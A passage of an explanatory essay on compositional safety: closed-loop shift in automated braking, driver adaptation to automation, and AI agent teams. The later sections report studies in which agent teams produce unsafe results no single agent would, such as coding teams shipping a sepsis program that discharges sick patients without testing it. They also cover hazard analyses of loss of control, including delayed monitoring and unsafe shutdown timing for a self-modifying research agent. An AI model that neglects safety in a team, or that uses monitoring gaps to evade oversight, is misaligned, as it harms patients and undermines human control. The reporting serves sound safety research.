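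The guarantee holds only if new rooms resemble the old ones and the chairs stay where they are. For the braking car, a "room" would be a stretch of road with its obstacle, and the margin would have to work from every distance and speed. If the obstacle is a pedestrian who hesitates because the car is braking late, the planner influences part of the "room" and the guarantee no longer applies.

An intermediate option is to give each region of *S* its own error limit. In the example at the start, the engineers could have reported 0.1 percent for distant views and 5 percent for close ones. The new planner changes how often each kind of view occurs, but that doesn't necessarily change either figure. The planner could still change a figure by shifting the situations within that region, for instance toward the closest of the close views. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents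 via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) allows for this by enlarging each region's error limit according to the region's size and an assumed cap on how quickly errors can change. Engineers still have to choose regions that separate the easy situations from the hard ones.

### Recalibrating until the system settles

The consistency condition becomes harder to meet when other road users react. Researchers call it *performative prediction* when a prediction influences what it predicts. If an app sends thousands of drivers down a street because it predicts the street will be empty, the street fills up. Similarly, if a car's model predicts that other road users will behave erratically, the car will keep its distance, which changes how they behave toward it.

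Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, write the consistency condition as an equation. Let *D* be the distribution of encounters, and let *T*(*D*) be the distribution that results when engineers set the safety margin from *D* and then let the car drive with it. The system is consistent when

*D** = *T*(*D**),

so that the data behind the margin match the encounters it produces. The method they propose is to measure, adjust the margin, drive, and measure again until the margin stops changing.

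They prove that this converges if the sensitivity of the margin to changes in the encounters, multiplied by the sensitivity of the encounters to changes in the margin, is less than 1. This condition has the same form as the one in the small-gain theorem. If the product is greater than 1, each adjustment of the margin can require a larger one after it.

In simulations with two vehicles, setting the margin only once made the car too cautious. It never collided, but it reached its goal in only 90.5 percent of runs, partly because the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Repeating the calibration and retraining the predictor each time raised the success rate to 97 percent, with collisions in 1.5 percent of runs. With three vehicles, a single calibration made the car not cautious enough. Vehicles were outside their predicted areas 40 percent of the time, when the target was 10 percent. Repeated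 calibration reduced this to 7 percent with retraining and 11 percent without it. When Binny and Dixit continued the process without retraining, the margins began to change again.

A stable solution may still be a bad one. If two cars each wait for the other, the data are consistent but neither car moves. The procedure also requires driving with margins that are not yet right, so engineers would want to run it in simulation first. The simulated road users would have to react as real ones do.

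The most direct remedy is to retest the whole car after every change. The test then uses *D*(new) itself, and engineers don't have to specify what a good image estimate is. To be 95 percent confident that the car fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, they need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and strictly speaking they must start the count again whenever they change the planner or retrain a perception module. Simulation makes this much testing practical, but the results depend on the simulator. In Gao and colleagues' study, one model passed 66 percent of turns in one simulator and 28 percent in another. Retesting the whole car also gives up the main advantage of modular verification, which is that engineers can reuse evidence about one part when another part changes.

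### Which failures escape which contracts

Closed-loop distribution shift is a strong objection to one kind of component guarantee, an average over inputs that another component helps to choose. It is a much weaker objection to contracts in general. The following failures of the braking car show the difference:

| Failure | Average error rate from old tests | Worst-case limit over a stated set *S* |
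|---|---|---|
| The new planner meets difficult views more often | Escapes | Covered |
| Rare errors all occur in one encounter, image after image | Escapes | Covered |
| The new planner takes the car outside *S* | Escapes | Covered, if the planner's contract forbids it |
| The car brakes on a clear road and a truck hits it | Escapes | Escapes, unless someone adds the truck |

The second failure doesn't require a new planner. An average of one bad image in 1,000 can come from scattered errors that the planner can ignore, or from 20 bad images in a row, which at 20 images per second means one second without a usable estimate.

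In the first three rows, some module breaks a limit that engineers could have stated for it, at least in terms of distances and speeds. No new kind of property appears when the modules run together, and a worst-case proof for each module would be enough. Engineers lack a way to obtain that proof for a camera on a real road. In the last row, the loss can occur even when every module keeps its worst-case limits, as it did in the three simulated crashes in which the car met all its contracts.

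## People who adapt to the automation

Just as replacing the braking car's planner can change what its camera captures, installing automatic braking can change how the driver drives. Engineers usually have to base their assumptions about drivers on people who have never used the system, and those people may drive differently once they have it.

The literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) defines *behavioral adaptation* as any change in behavior that a safety measure triggers. *Risk compensation* is the narrower idea that people take more risks because they feel safer. Gibson and Crooks described it in 1938. In their example, a driver with better brakes soon learns how much sooner the car stops and keeps only the same relative margin as before.

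Adaptation, unlike mode confusion, does not require a mistaken belief. A driver may understand automatic braking perfectly and follow the car ahead more closely for that reason. Adaptation also differs from misuse, which means using a system in a way its maker forbids, because a driver who follows slightly more closely may be breaking no rule. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey that ranked misuse and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems.

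### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behavior in 1985 and 1986. According to Vrolix, the taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often braked very hard.

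This is unusually good evidence because the drivers were assigned their brakes at random and the cars were otherwise identical. But one company's taxis have a limited number of accidents, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis driving between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with ABS followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without it. The study was observational, so the two groups of drivers may also have differed in other ways.

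Accident statistics alone can't show that drivers adapted. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, started a research program because cars with ABS seemed to collide with other vehicles less often but run off the road alone more often. TRL, a British transport research organization, found more accidents among older drivers of cars with ABS, but suggested explanations other than risk-taking, such as differences in physical strength.

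### How a shorter gap uses up a safety gain

Suppose the braking car is following another car at 20 meters per second when the car ahead brakes to a stop. Both cars slow by 8 meters per second squared, so the follower's only disadvantage is its delay before braking. With a delay of *r* seconds, it needs a gap of at least 20*r* meters. Assume that an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake and the automation takes 0.5. The Oslo taxis supply the two following distances:

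| Who brakes | Time gap | Distance available | Distance needed | To spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, no automation | 2.8 s | 56 m | 30 m | 26 m |
| Automation, old gap | 2.8 s | 56 m | 10 m | 46 m |
| Automation, new gap | 2.2 s | 44 m | 10 m | 34 m |
| Driver, after the automation misses the car ahead | 2.2 s | 44 m | 30 m | 14 m |

Engineers who measured following distances before the release would expect the automation to add 20 meters of margin. It adds only eight, because drivers adapt by following 12 meters closer. The car is still safer than before when the automation works, but when it fails to detect the car ahead, the driver has 12 meters less margin than with no automation.

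If the driver has also started to glance at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to brake, the car needs a gap of 50 meters. It would have stopped with six meters to spare at the old gap, but at the new one it hits the car ahead at about 35 km/h. The Oslo drivers had better brakes, not automatic ones, so the example shows how the effect works but not how large it is.

### Speed and attention

For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (2022), Monfort, Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 40 Boston-area drivers for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the drivers were speeding 95 percent of the time with adaptive cruise control on and 77 percent of the time without it. When they sped, they exceeded the limit by 7.0 mph with cruise control and 6.1 mph without. Claims Journal's *Adaptive Cruise Control Raises Crash Risks, U.S. Study Finds* (2021) reports an estimate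 that the faster speeds raise the risk of a fatal crash by 10 percent. That estimate leaves out any benefit from the system keeping a steady distance. Drivers may also switch the system on when they already intend to go fast.

Partial automation adds continuous steering to cruise control but still requires the driver to watch the road. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, filmed 29 people who drove a Volvo with such a system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. They measured how much of the time drivers were doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming:

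| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

If the trial had ended after two weeks, the results from groups A and B would have suggested that automation makes drivers more attentive. But the later figures for these groups are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7 percent is about nine minutes. Volvo's software also changed between groups, and group C's training put more emphasis on the system's benefits, so it isn't clear why group C was distracted from the start.

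Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, show more clearly that people can adapt to automation without being confused by it. They followed 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot for a month. If Autopilot did not detect a hand moving the steering wheel, it flashed a light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that went past the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In the periods around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points.

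These drivers learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became unpleasant. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran both studies with MIT, made a similar point in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. He said that if drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds," they will do that.

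Other evidence is more encouraging. The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) argues that errors from a wrong mental model should fade with experience, while harm from adaptation should persist or grow. In the study, 48 people drove a simulator in four sessions, with cruise control, lane-keeping assistance, both or neither, and faced staged emergencies in the first and last sessions. Drivers with assistance directed more of their attention to the road ahead, and adaptation was not associated with worse responses to the emergencies.

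Four sessions may be too few for adaptation to appear. The AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* compares drivers observed for a year in their own cars with drivers who borrowed cars for a month. The owners did more secondary tasks with the automation on than off, but the borrowers did not, perhaps because they were still testing the system. In a more recent simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people looked at a tablet more often under automation than when driving manually, but this compares the two modes, not early and late use.

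Automation's effect on drivers has to be judged against manual driving. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* points out that a driver filmed asleep in a self-steering car might also have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and run off the road.

### Why people rarely give back the whole gain

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers used the added protection to drive more intensively. His theory doesn't specify how much of the safety gain drivers give up. The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis* holds that people adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches the risk they accept, so no safety device helps for long unless it changes how much risk people accept. Supporters cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967, after which deaths and injuries fell sharply while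 drivers felt at risk, then returned to earlier levels within a year.

Evidence on seat belts counts against Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. Vrolix describes Evans and Graham's study of deaths in 50 US states from 1975 to 1987. Seat belt laws reduced deaths among people in cars by about 8 percent, roughly as engineers had predicted. Evans and Graham therefore rejected the theory, although they found some increase in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of risk compensation in HIV prevention, says that later work showed Peltzman's original findings to be wrong.

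Adaptation also varies between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* uses a year of national records from Israel and found that safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets only where there were also parking tickets, which the researchers took as a sign of a driver prone to violations. Some adaptation is beneficial. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, researchers interviewed 103 Tesla drivers, some of whom reported driving less aggressively with Autopilot on.

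In Hedlund's framework, which Vrolix summarizes, people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behavior and they are free to do so. Drivers may not notice emergency braking for months, but they can notice cruise control whenever it is on. This may help explain why, as Reagan and colleagues report, cars with crash-avoidance systems repeatedly have fewer crashes than cars without them.

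A rough calculation suggests how much the loss of attention matters. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) says that looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. Suppose every moment of distraction in the Volvo study doubled the risk. Going from group B's early manual driving (12.8 percent distracted) to its later driving with Pilot Assist (24.7 percent) would then raise the average risk by

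1.247/1.128 − 1 ≈ 11%.

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so even a modest loss of driver attention could make it harmful on balance. A system that prevented a third of crashes would still be well worth having despite such a loss.

### How other people treat driverless cars

Pedestrians and other drivers can adapt too, and they have had no training and signed no user agreement. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a driverless car chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat the car the same way every day, and the careful days turn out safer. If the company then releases thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting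 them off, which removes some of the measured safety benefit.

Bell and colleagues cite reports that people do bully cautious driverless cars, but the reports don't establish how common this is. Experiments on first encounters can't establish it either, because the participants haven't had a chance to learn that such a car always stops. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), for example, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car seat costume, so that the car looked driverless, and observed how 67 people dealt with it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most interactions went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross.

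*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, finds that few simulations let human drivers adapt to automated cars. It adds that building such simulations would require data that follow people over time as automated cars become more common, and that these data do not yet exist at scale.

### Assumptions that allow for adaptation

A worst-case proof covers everything people could physically do, so it would still hold however their habits changed, but it would require very cautious driving. To be sure of stopping for anyone who steps out one meter ahead, a car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared could pass people at the curb at no more than 14 km/h, even if it reacted instantly.

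*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) assumes less extreme behavior. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns rules of careful driving into formulas, including rules about following distance, cutting in and places with limited visibility. For a car at speed *v* behind another at speed *u*, the minimum safe distance is

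*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*.

Here *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the maximum acceleration the car might have during that time, *b* is the minimum braking it will then apply, and *c* is the maximum braking the car ahead might apply. If both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, *ρ* is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 3, 6 and 8 meters per second squared, the distance is about 24 meters. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the distance would be 49 meters. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long.

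If all road users obeyed the rules, they would not collide. If some do not, a car that obeys may still crash, but it will not have caused the crash. That distinction is useful to a court or an insurer, but when a car brakes and a truck following too closely hits it, the people in the car are still hurt. Adaptation can also make the assumption that road users obey the rules less accurate over time. People who trust driverless cars to stop may become less careful around them.

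Engineers can instead model how people respond. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken. Pedestrians who know that a driverless car will always stop can cross whenever they like, which slows the car down. To build such a game, the modeler must specify what each player wants, and usually assumes that players pursue it rationally.

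Bell and colleagues drop the assumption of rationality. In their model, what happens next may depend on the car's action and also directly on its *policy*, meaning the probability with which it takes each action. They adapt a puzzle from decision theory, Newcomb's problem, which they compare to a car that other drivers may cut off. Let *p* be the probability that the car holds its course instead of yielding. The average rewards are

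hold: 10*p*  and  yield: 5 + 10*p*.

In any single encounter, yielding is better by 5. But both rewards rise with *p*, because people are less likely to cut off a car that is known for holding its course. Averaged over both actions, the reward is 5 + 5*p*, so always holding earns 10 and always yielding earns 5. Bell and colleagues prove that a common type of learning program, which estimates the value of each action and increasingly picks the best, can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best ones under the rewards that policy produces. Here that policy is always yielding, which earns half the possible reward. The reward does not measure safety, but the example shows how learning from single encounters can miss the effect of a reputation.

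The remaining option is to keep measuring after release. This requires no theory of how people adapt, but some harm may occur before anyone detects the change. The records can also be poor. In the IIHS study of phone use, data from safe-driving apps showed phone use shortly before 7 to 8 percent of crashes, while police reports recorded it in less than 1 percent of the same crashes. The wrong measure can also hide the problem. A company that counted only Autopilot's later-stage alerts would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

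### What a contract can express

A contract can state the worst-case assumption and the RSS assumption because each describes a set of permitted histories. Drivers' response to the car's policy is harder to express, because a history records that the car yielded in a given encounter but not how likely it was to yield, and the drivers in Bell and colleagues' model respond to that likelihood. If people learn only from what the car has done, engineers can extend the history to include earlier encounters and make the assumption about today's drivers depend on them. They can also use a parametric contract, which makes a different assumption about drivers for each version of the automation. For example, it might assume a gap of at least 2.8 seconds if the car only warns the driver and 2.2 seconds if it also brakes. The guarantee then has to hold at the gap assumed for the version on sale, which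 is the consistency condition again.

The notation can accommodate adaptation, but someone still has to find the numbers, and a new design has no experienced users to measure. A contract at least shows engineers what to measure. If the proof assumes a gap of 2.2 seconds and cars on the road record gaps of 1.8 seconds, the engineers know that the proof no longer applies, even if nobody has crashed.

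Sometimes designers can make the assumption unnecessary. Cruise control that offers no gap shorter than 2.8 seconds prevents drivers from choosing a shorter one while it is on. Attention is harder to enforce, as Autopilot's alerts showed, though design may still influence it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which drivers whose cars let them steer a little without switching the automation off were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey recorded only what drivers said they would do, so engineers would still have to check what they do on the road.

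## Teams of AI agents

A *language-model agent* is a language model together with a *harness*, the software that lets it act. The harness gives the model instructions, stores its memory and runs the tools it calls, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The harness then returns the results to the model, which selects the next action. In a team, several agents send one another messages or work on the same files, so much of each agent's input comes from the others.

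Developers mostly test one agent working for one user. The results may not hold for a team, even if every member runs on the same model. An agent that takes care over safety when it works alone may not do so in a team of nine copies. Testing teams is expensive, and there are far more possible teams than agents. From 20 kinds of agent, a company can assemble 15,504 teams of five different kinds.

### Two harmless agents and a forbidden payment

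Suppose a company forbids payments to suppliers nobody has checked. One agent can add suppliers to the company's list, and another can approve payments to suppliers on the list. If the first agent adds an unchecked supplier, the second can approve a payment to it, although neither agent could make that payment alone.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a theorem about such cases. A rule says that certain capabilities, when all are present, make another one available. The *closure* of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains *A* and everything the rules can add to it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Let *u*₁ be adding suppliers, *u*₂ approving payments and *f* the forbidden payment, with a single rule that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Then

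cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁},  cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂},  but  cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

The team is unsafe even though each agent is safe on its own. This could not happen if every rule needed only one capability, because any unsafe team would then have a member that could reach the forbidden capability *f* alone.

Spera admits that the mathematics is not new. Logicians knew that combining safe sets can have unsafe consequences, and security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. The machine that must not have its power on while its door is open has the same structure. Spera's contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents and to analyze recorded tasks. Of 900 tool-use tasks from two public collections, 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. But such a step can be harmless, as when a travel itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel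 booking, so the figure does not show how often teams become unsafe.

Spera concludes that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee of safety, however well people design the components. That is true if the validation only asks whether each agent is safe by itself. But Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, which makes a more cautious test possible. The company chooses one safe set *S* and approves an agent only if all its capabilities belong to *S*. For any team of approved agents with capabilities *A*₁ to *Aₙ*,

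*A*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Aₙ* ⊆ *S*,

so the team is safe. If *S* is {*u*₁}, agents may add suppliers but only people may approve payments. This test looks at one agent at a time and never lets an unsafe team through. Its cost is that it rejects some safe teams, such as two agents that can only approve payments.

A contract rejects fewer teams. The contract for the agent that adds suppliers can assume that no teammate can approve payments. The compatibility check then fails if the other agent approves payments, and passes if every teammate's contract rules that capability out. Spera's own test for teams also works from facts about the members, since it merges their lists of capabilities and looks for a dangerous combination. The theorem therefore supports only the weaker claim.

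One of the side results is wrong. It implies that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, but in the example, *u*₁ adds only itself to the empty set and adds both itself and *f* to {*u*₂}. The theorem about teams does not depend on this result.

### Why no approved list can be exact

Franco and Gershenson prove a related result about agents that exchange messages. For each number *k*, they define a sender α*ₖ* that sends *k* to its partner, and a receiver β*ₖ* that runs a dangerous program if *k* arrives and otherwise stops. Every agent is safe alone, because a sender runs nothing and a receiver without a partner gets no message. Sender α*ᵢ* and receiver β*ⱼ* are unsafe together exactly when *i* = *j*.

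Now suppose someone has a list of approved agents, and a pair is safe exactly when both its members are on the list.

1. α₁ and β₂ are safe together, so both are on the list.
2. α₂ and β₁ are safe together, so both are on the list.
3. α₁ and β₁ are therefore both on the list, but they are unsafe together.

So no such list can exist. As with McCullough's connected computers, being secure alone is the wrong property to check.

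The first two steps work only because the list has to include every agent that belongs to some safe pair. A more cautious list could admit only agents that never run the dangerous program, whatever message they receive. It would include all the senders but none of the receivers, and every team drawn from it would be safe by Franco and Gershenson's definition. Contracts can even be exact for this family. If β₂'s contract assumes that it never receives a 2, and α₁'s guarantees that it sends only 1, the two contracts are compatible, while those of α₂ and β₂ are not.

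Another of their results shows a limit of cautious lists. Two agents can together carry out a dangerous computation without either one running the dangerous program. One runs a harmless program, and the other runs a different program on the result. The basic definition counts this team as safe, so anyone writing a useful list has to consider what the approved programs can do in sequence. That is easy for some tools. If every approved tool can only read files, no sequence of them will delete one. But if an approved tool can run any code it receives, approving tools by name no longer limits what the agents can compute.

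Partitioning can still limit what the computation affects. Code on a machine with no route to the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever it computes. Engineers can therefore establish the assumption that a capability is absent, provided they find every route.

Engineers could check the whole team instead. Franco and Gershenson prove that this is always possible in principle if the agents' memory, messages and running time are limited and a program can recognize the dangerous requests. But a team of nine agents with 1,000 possible states each can be in 10²⁷ states. They also show that checking a large team is extremely hard in the worst case, even when each member is trivial to check. No fast exact method can therefore work for all teams unless a widely held conjecture about computing is false, though ordinary teams may not be this hard to check.

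### Safe updates that fail together

The same problem can arise inside a single agent, because some harnesses now update their own memory, instructions and tools. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the forbidden payment. One update adds Bob to a group of authorized people, and another lets the group use a bank account. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

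To find real cases, the researchers ran the same task four times: with the original harness, with each of two updates alone, and with both. They kept a pair of updates only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and could still do its job with either update alone. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm. The agent used Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, throughout.

| Benchmark | Pairs kept | Unsafe together |
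|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates, out of 716, that were unsafe together although every single update and every pair was safe. Testing all pairs would therefore have missed these failures. The rates vary widely because the researchers built the pairs differently for each benchmark, and the rates do not estimate how common such failures are in practice.

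Zhang and colleagues then built a monitor that records which updates might interact and checks an action when all the parts of a recorded combination become active. It reduced the 43 pairwise failures to three while checking 20 to 34 percent of actions. Checking every action left one failure but took much longer. The selective monitor uses a language model to identify plausible combinations, so it can miss an interaction that the model does not flag.

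### When nobody tests the whole program

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the agents had the same goals, and no single capability was forbidden. They had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

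No program can meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14. A program that stays within budget therefore misses at least half the cases, and the experiment measures which goal the agents give up.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders could not message one another. All the agents in a team used the same Anthropic model, and the researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

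A second task was to recommend news articles from a collection whose most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing a single agent would not have revealed any of these gaps, and testing a team on one task would have poorly predicted the results on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*. They used a language model to review the agents' records and found that, in the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient data, to notice that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to four points, which was no longer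 statistically significant.

That is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers did not assign the behaviors at random. The model that labeled the records also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having other agents review each coder's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the single agent's range on the sepsis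 task and within a few points of the single agent on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind on the news task.

Leveson's accident model fits these results well. Each coder controlled one part, but no controller was responsible for the constraint that the finished program must not send sick patients away. The safety lead took on that role and provided the missing feedback by testing the whole program. The document alone did not lead to more testing, and seems to have worked by making the coders' individual decisions more cautious.

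### Agents that work for different people

Agents may also serve users who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings. In three of these, Claude Opus 5 achieved the following shares of the best possible result:

| What the users shared | One coordinator | An agent for each user, with messages |
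|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |

The fourth setting was a group order or booking in which one user had made a specific request. The coordinators honored the request about twice as often as the teams. Most of these outcomes measure how well the agents did their work, but some involve safety. In the clinic, for example, urgent patients needed appointments before a deadline.

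The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four agents to 16. With the group bookings, the problem was timing. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that completed the booking, but that agent had the message in front of it only about half to two-thirds of the time. This resembles the train door controller that acts on an old speed reading.

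The remedies also differed. On the computing budget, small and medium-sized teams outperformed the coordinator when they had a team lead who ranked jobs by value. In the bookings, allowing only a lead to complete the order worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. A software rule that blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages did help. With Opus 5, 73 percent of previously failed cases succeeded under this rule, compared with 46 percent on a plain rerun. More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other did better than those that could, at 81 percent compared with 70 percent in the cases that both ran.

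Paliskara and colleagues can't separate every effect of using several agents, because the coordinator also has all the requests in one place. But an engineer choosing between the two designs also needs to know about that advantage.

Knowing exactly how often each agent makes each choice may not be enough to predict what a group will do. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services, and each agent's instructions included a random number. The experiment used the same set of instructions in two arrangements, one where all nine agents in a group had the same number and one where they had different numbers. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both arrangements, but the groups' results differed markedly. If nine agents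 each choose a service by tossing their own coin, they usually spread out, but if they all use the same toss, they all choose the same service, even though each agent's odds are unchanged.

### Hazard analysis of AI developers

STPA starts from the whole system, so it can include the company that uses the agents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines a company whose research agent can read and change its code, and lists six losses and 18 hazards. The command to shut the agent down can be unsafe in all four of the ways STPA considers. The company may fail to give it while sensitive data is leaking, give it when nothing is wrong, give it too late, or keep the agent off for too long.

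*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analyzes a generic developer reconstructed from public documents. Safety staff oversee the engineers and a coding agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety staff stop the agent only after it has produced harmful output. This could happen without any part failing, if a warning is waiting in a queue or if the staff see the danger but approval takes too long. The documents describe monitoring with a delay of about 30 minutes, during which an agent acting every ten seconds would take 180 actions.

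They also used two related methods. First, they compared the published rules with what a complete control loop needs. They found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with authority to reduce it, though such a role may exist without being public. Second, they looked for ways in which ordinary work can weaken safeguards. For example, when a company upgrades its model, the agent's behavior changes suddenly, but the monitors are still set up for the old model. Leveson would call this asynchronous evolution.

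Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice or rank them by likelihood. They also acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure, and that using a language model to propose the loss scenarios may have affected what the analysts considered. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) had closer access to developers for some of the three case studies in *From Silos to Systems*, which covered a sepsis warning for premature infants, automatic insulin doses and image generators. They found that STPA's steps carried over to AI but needed adjusting for systems with opaque workings and complex outputs.

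None of these analyses made predictions that someone then compared with what happened. Teams of agents would make such a test fairly easy. For the sepsis team, an analyst might write that the manager accepts the program when nobody has run it on patient records, perhaps because each coder expects another to do it. This finding leads almost directly to appointing a safety lead, but an analyst who already knows the results could easily write it. In a fair test, the analyst would finish before the agents started, and researchers would then run the team many times and count the failures the analysis had missed.
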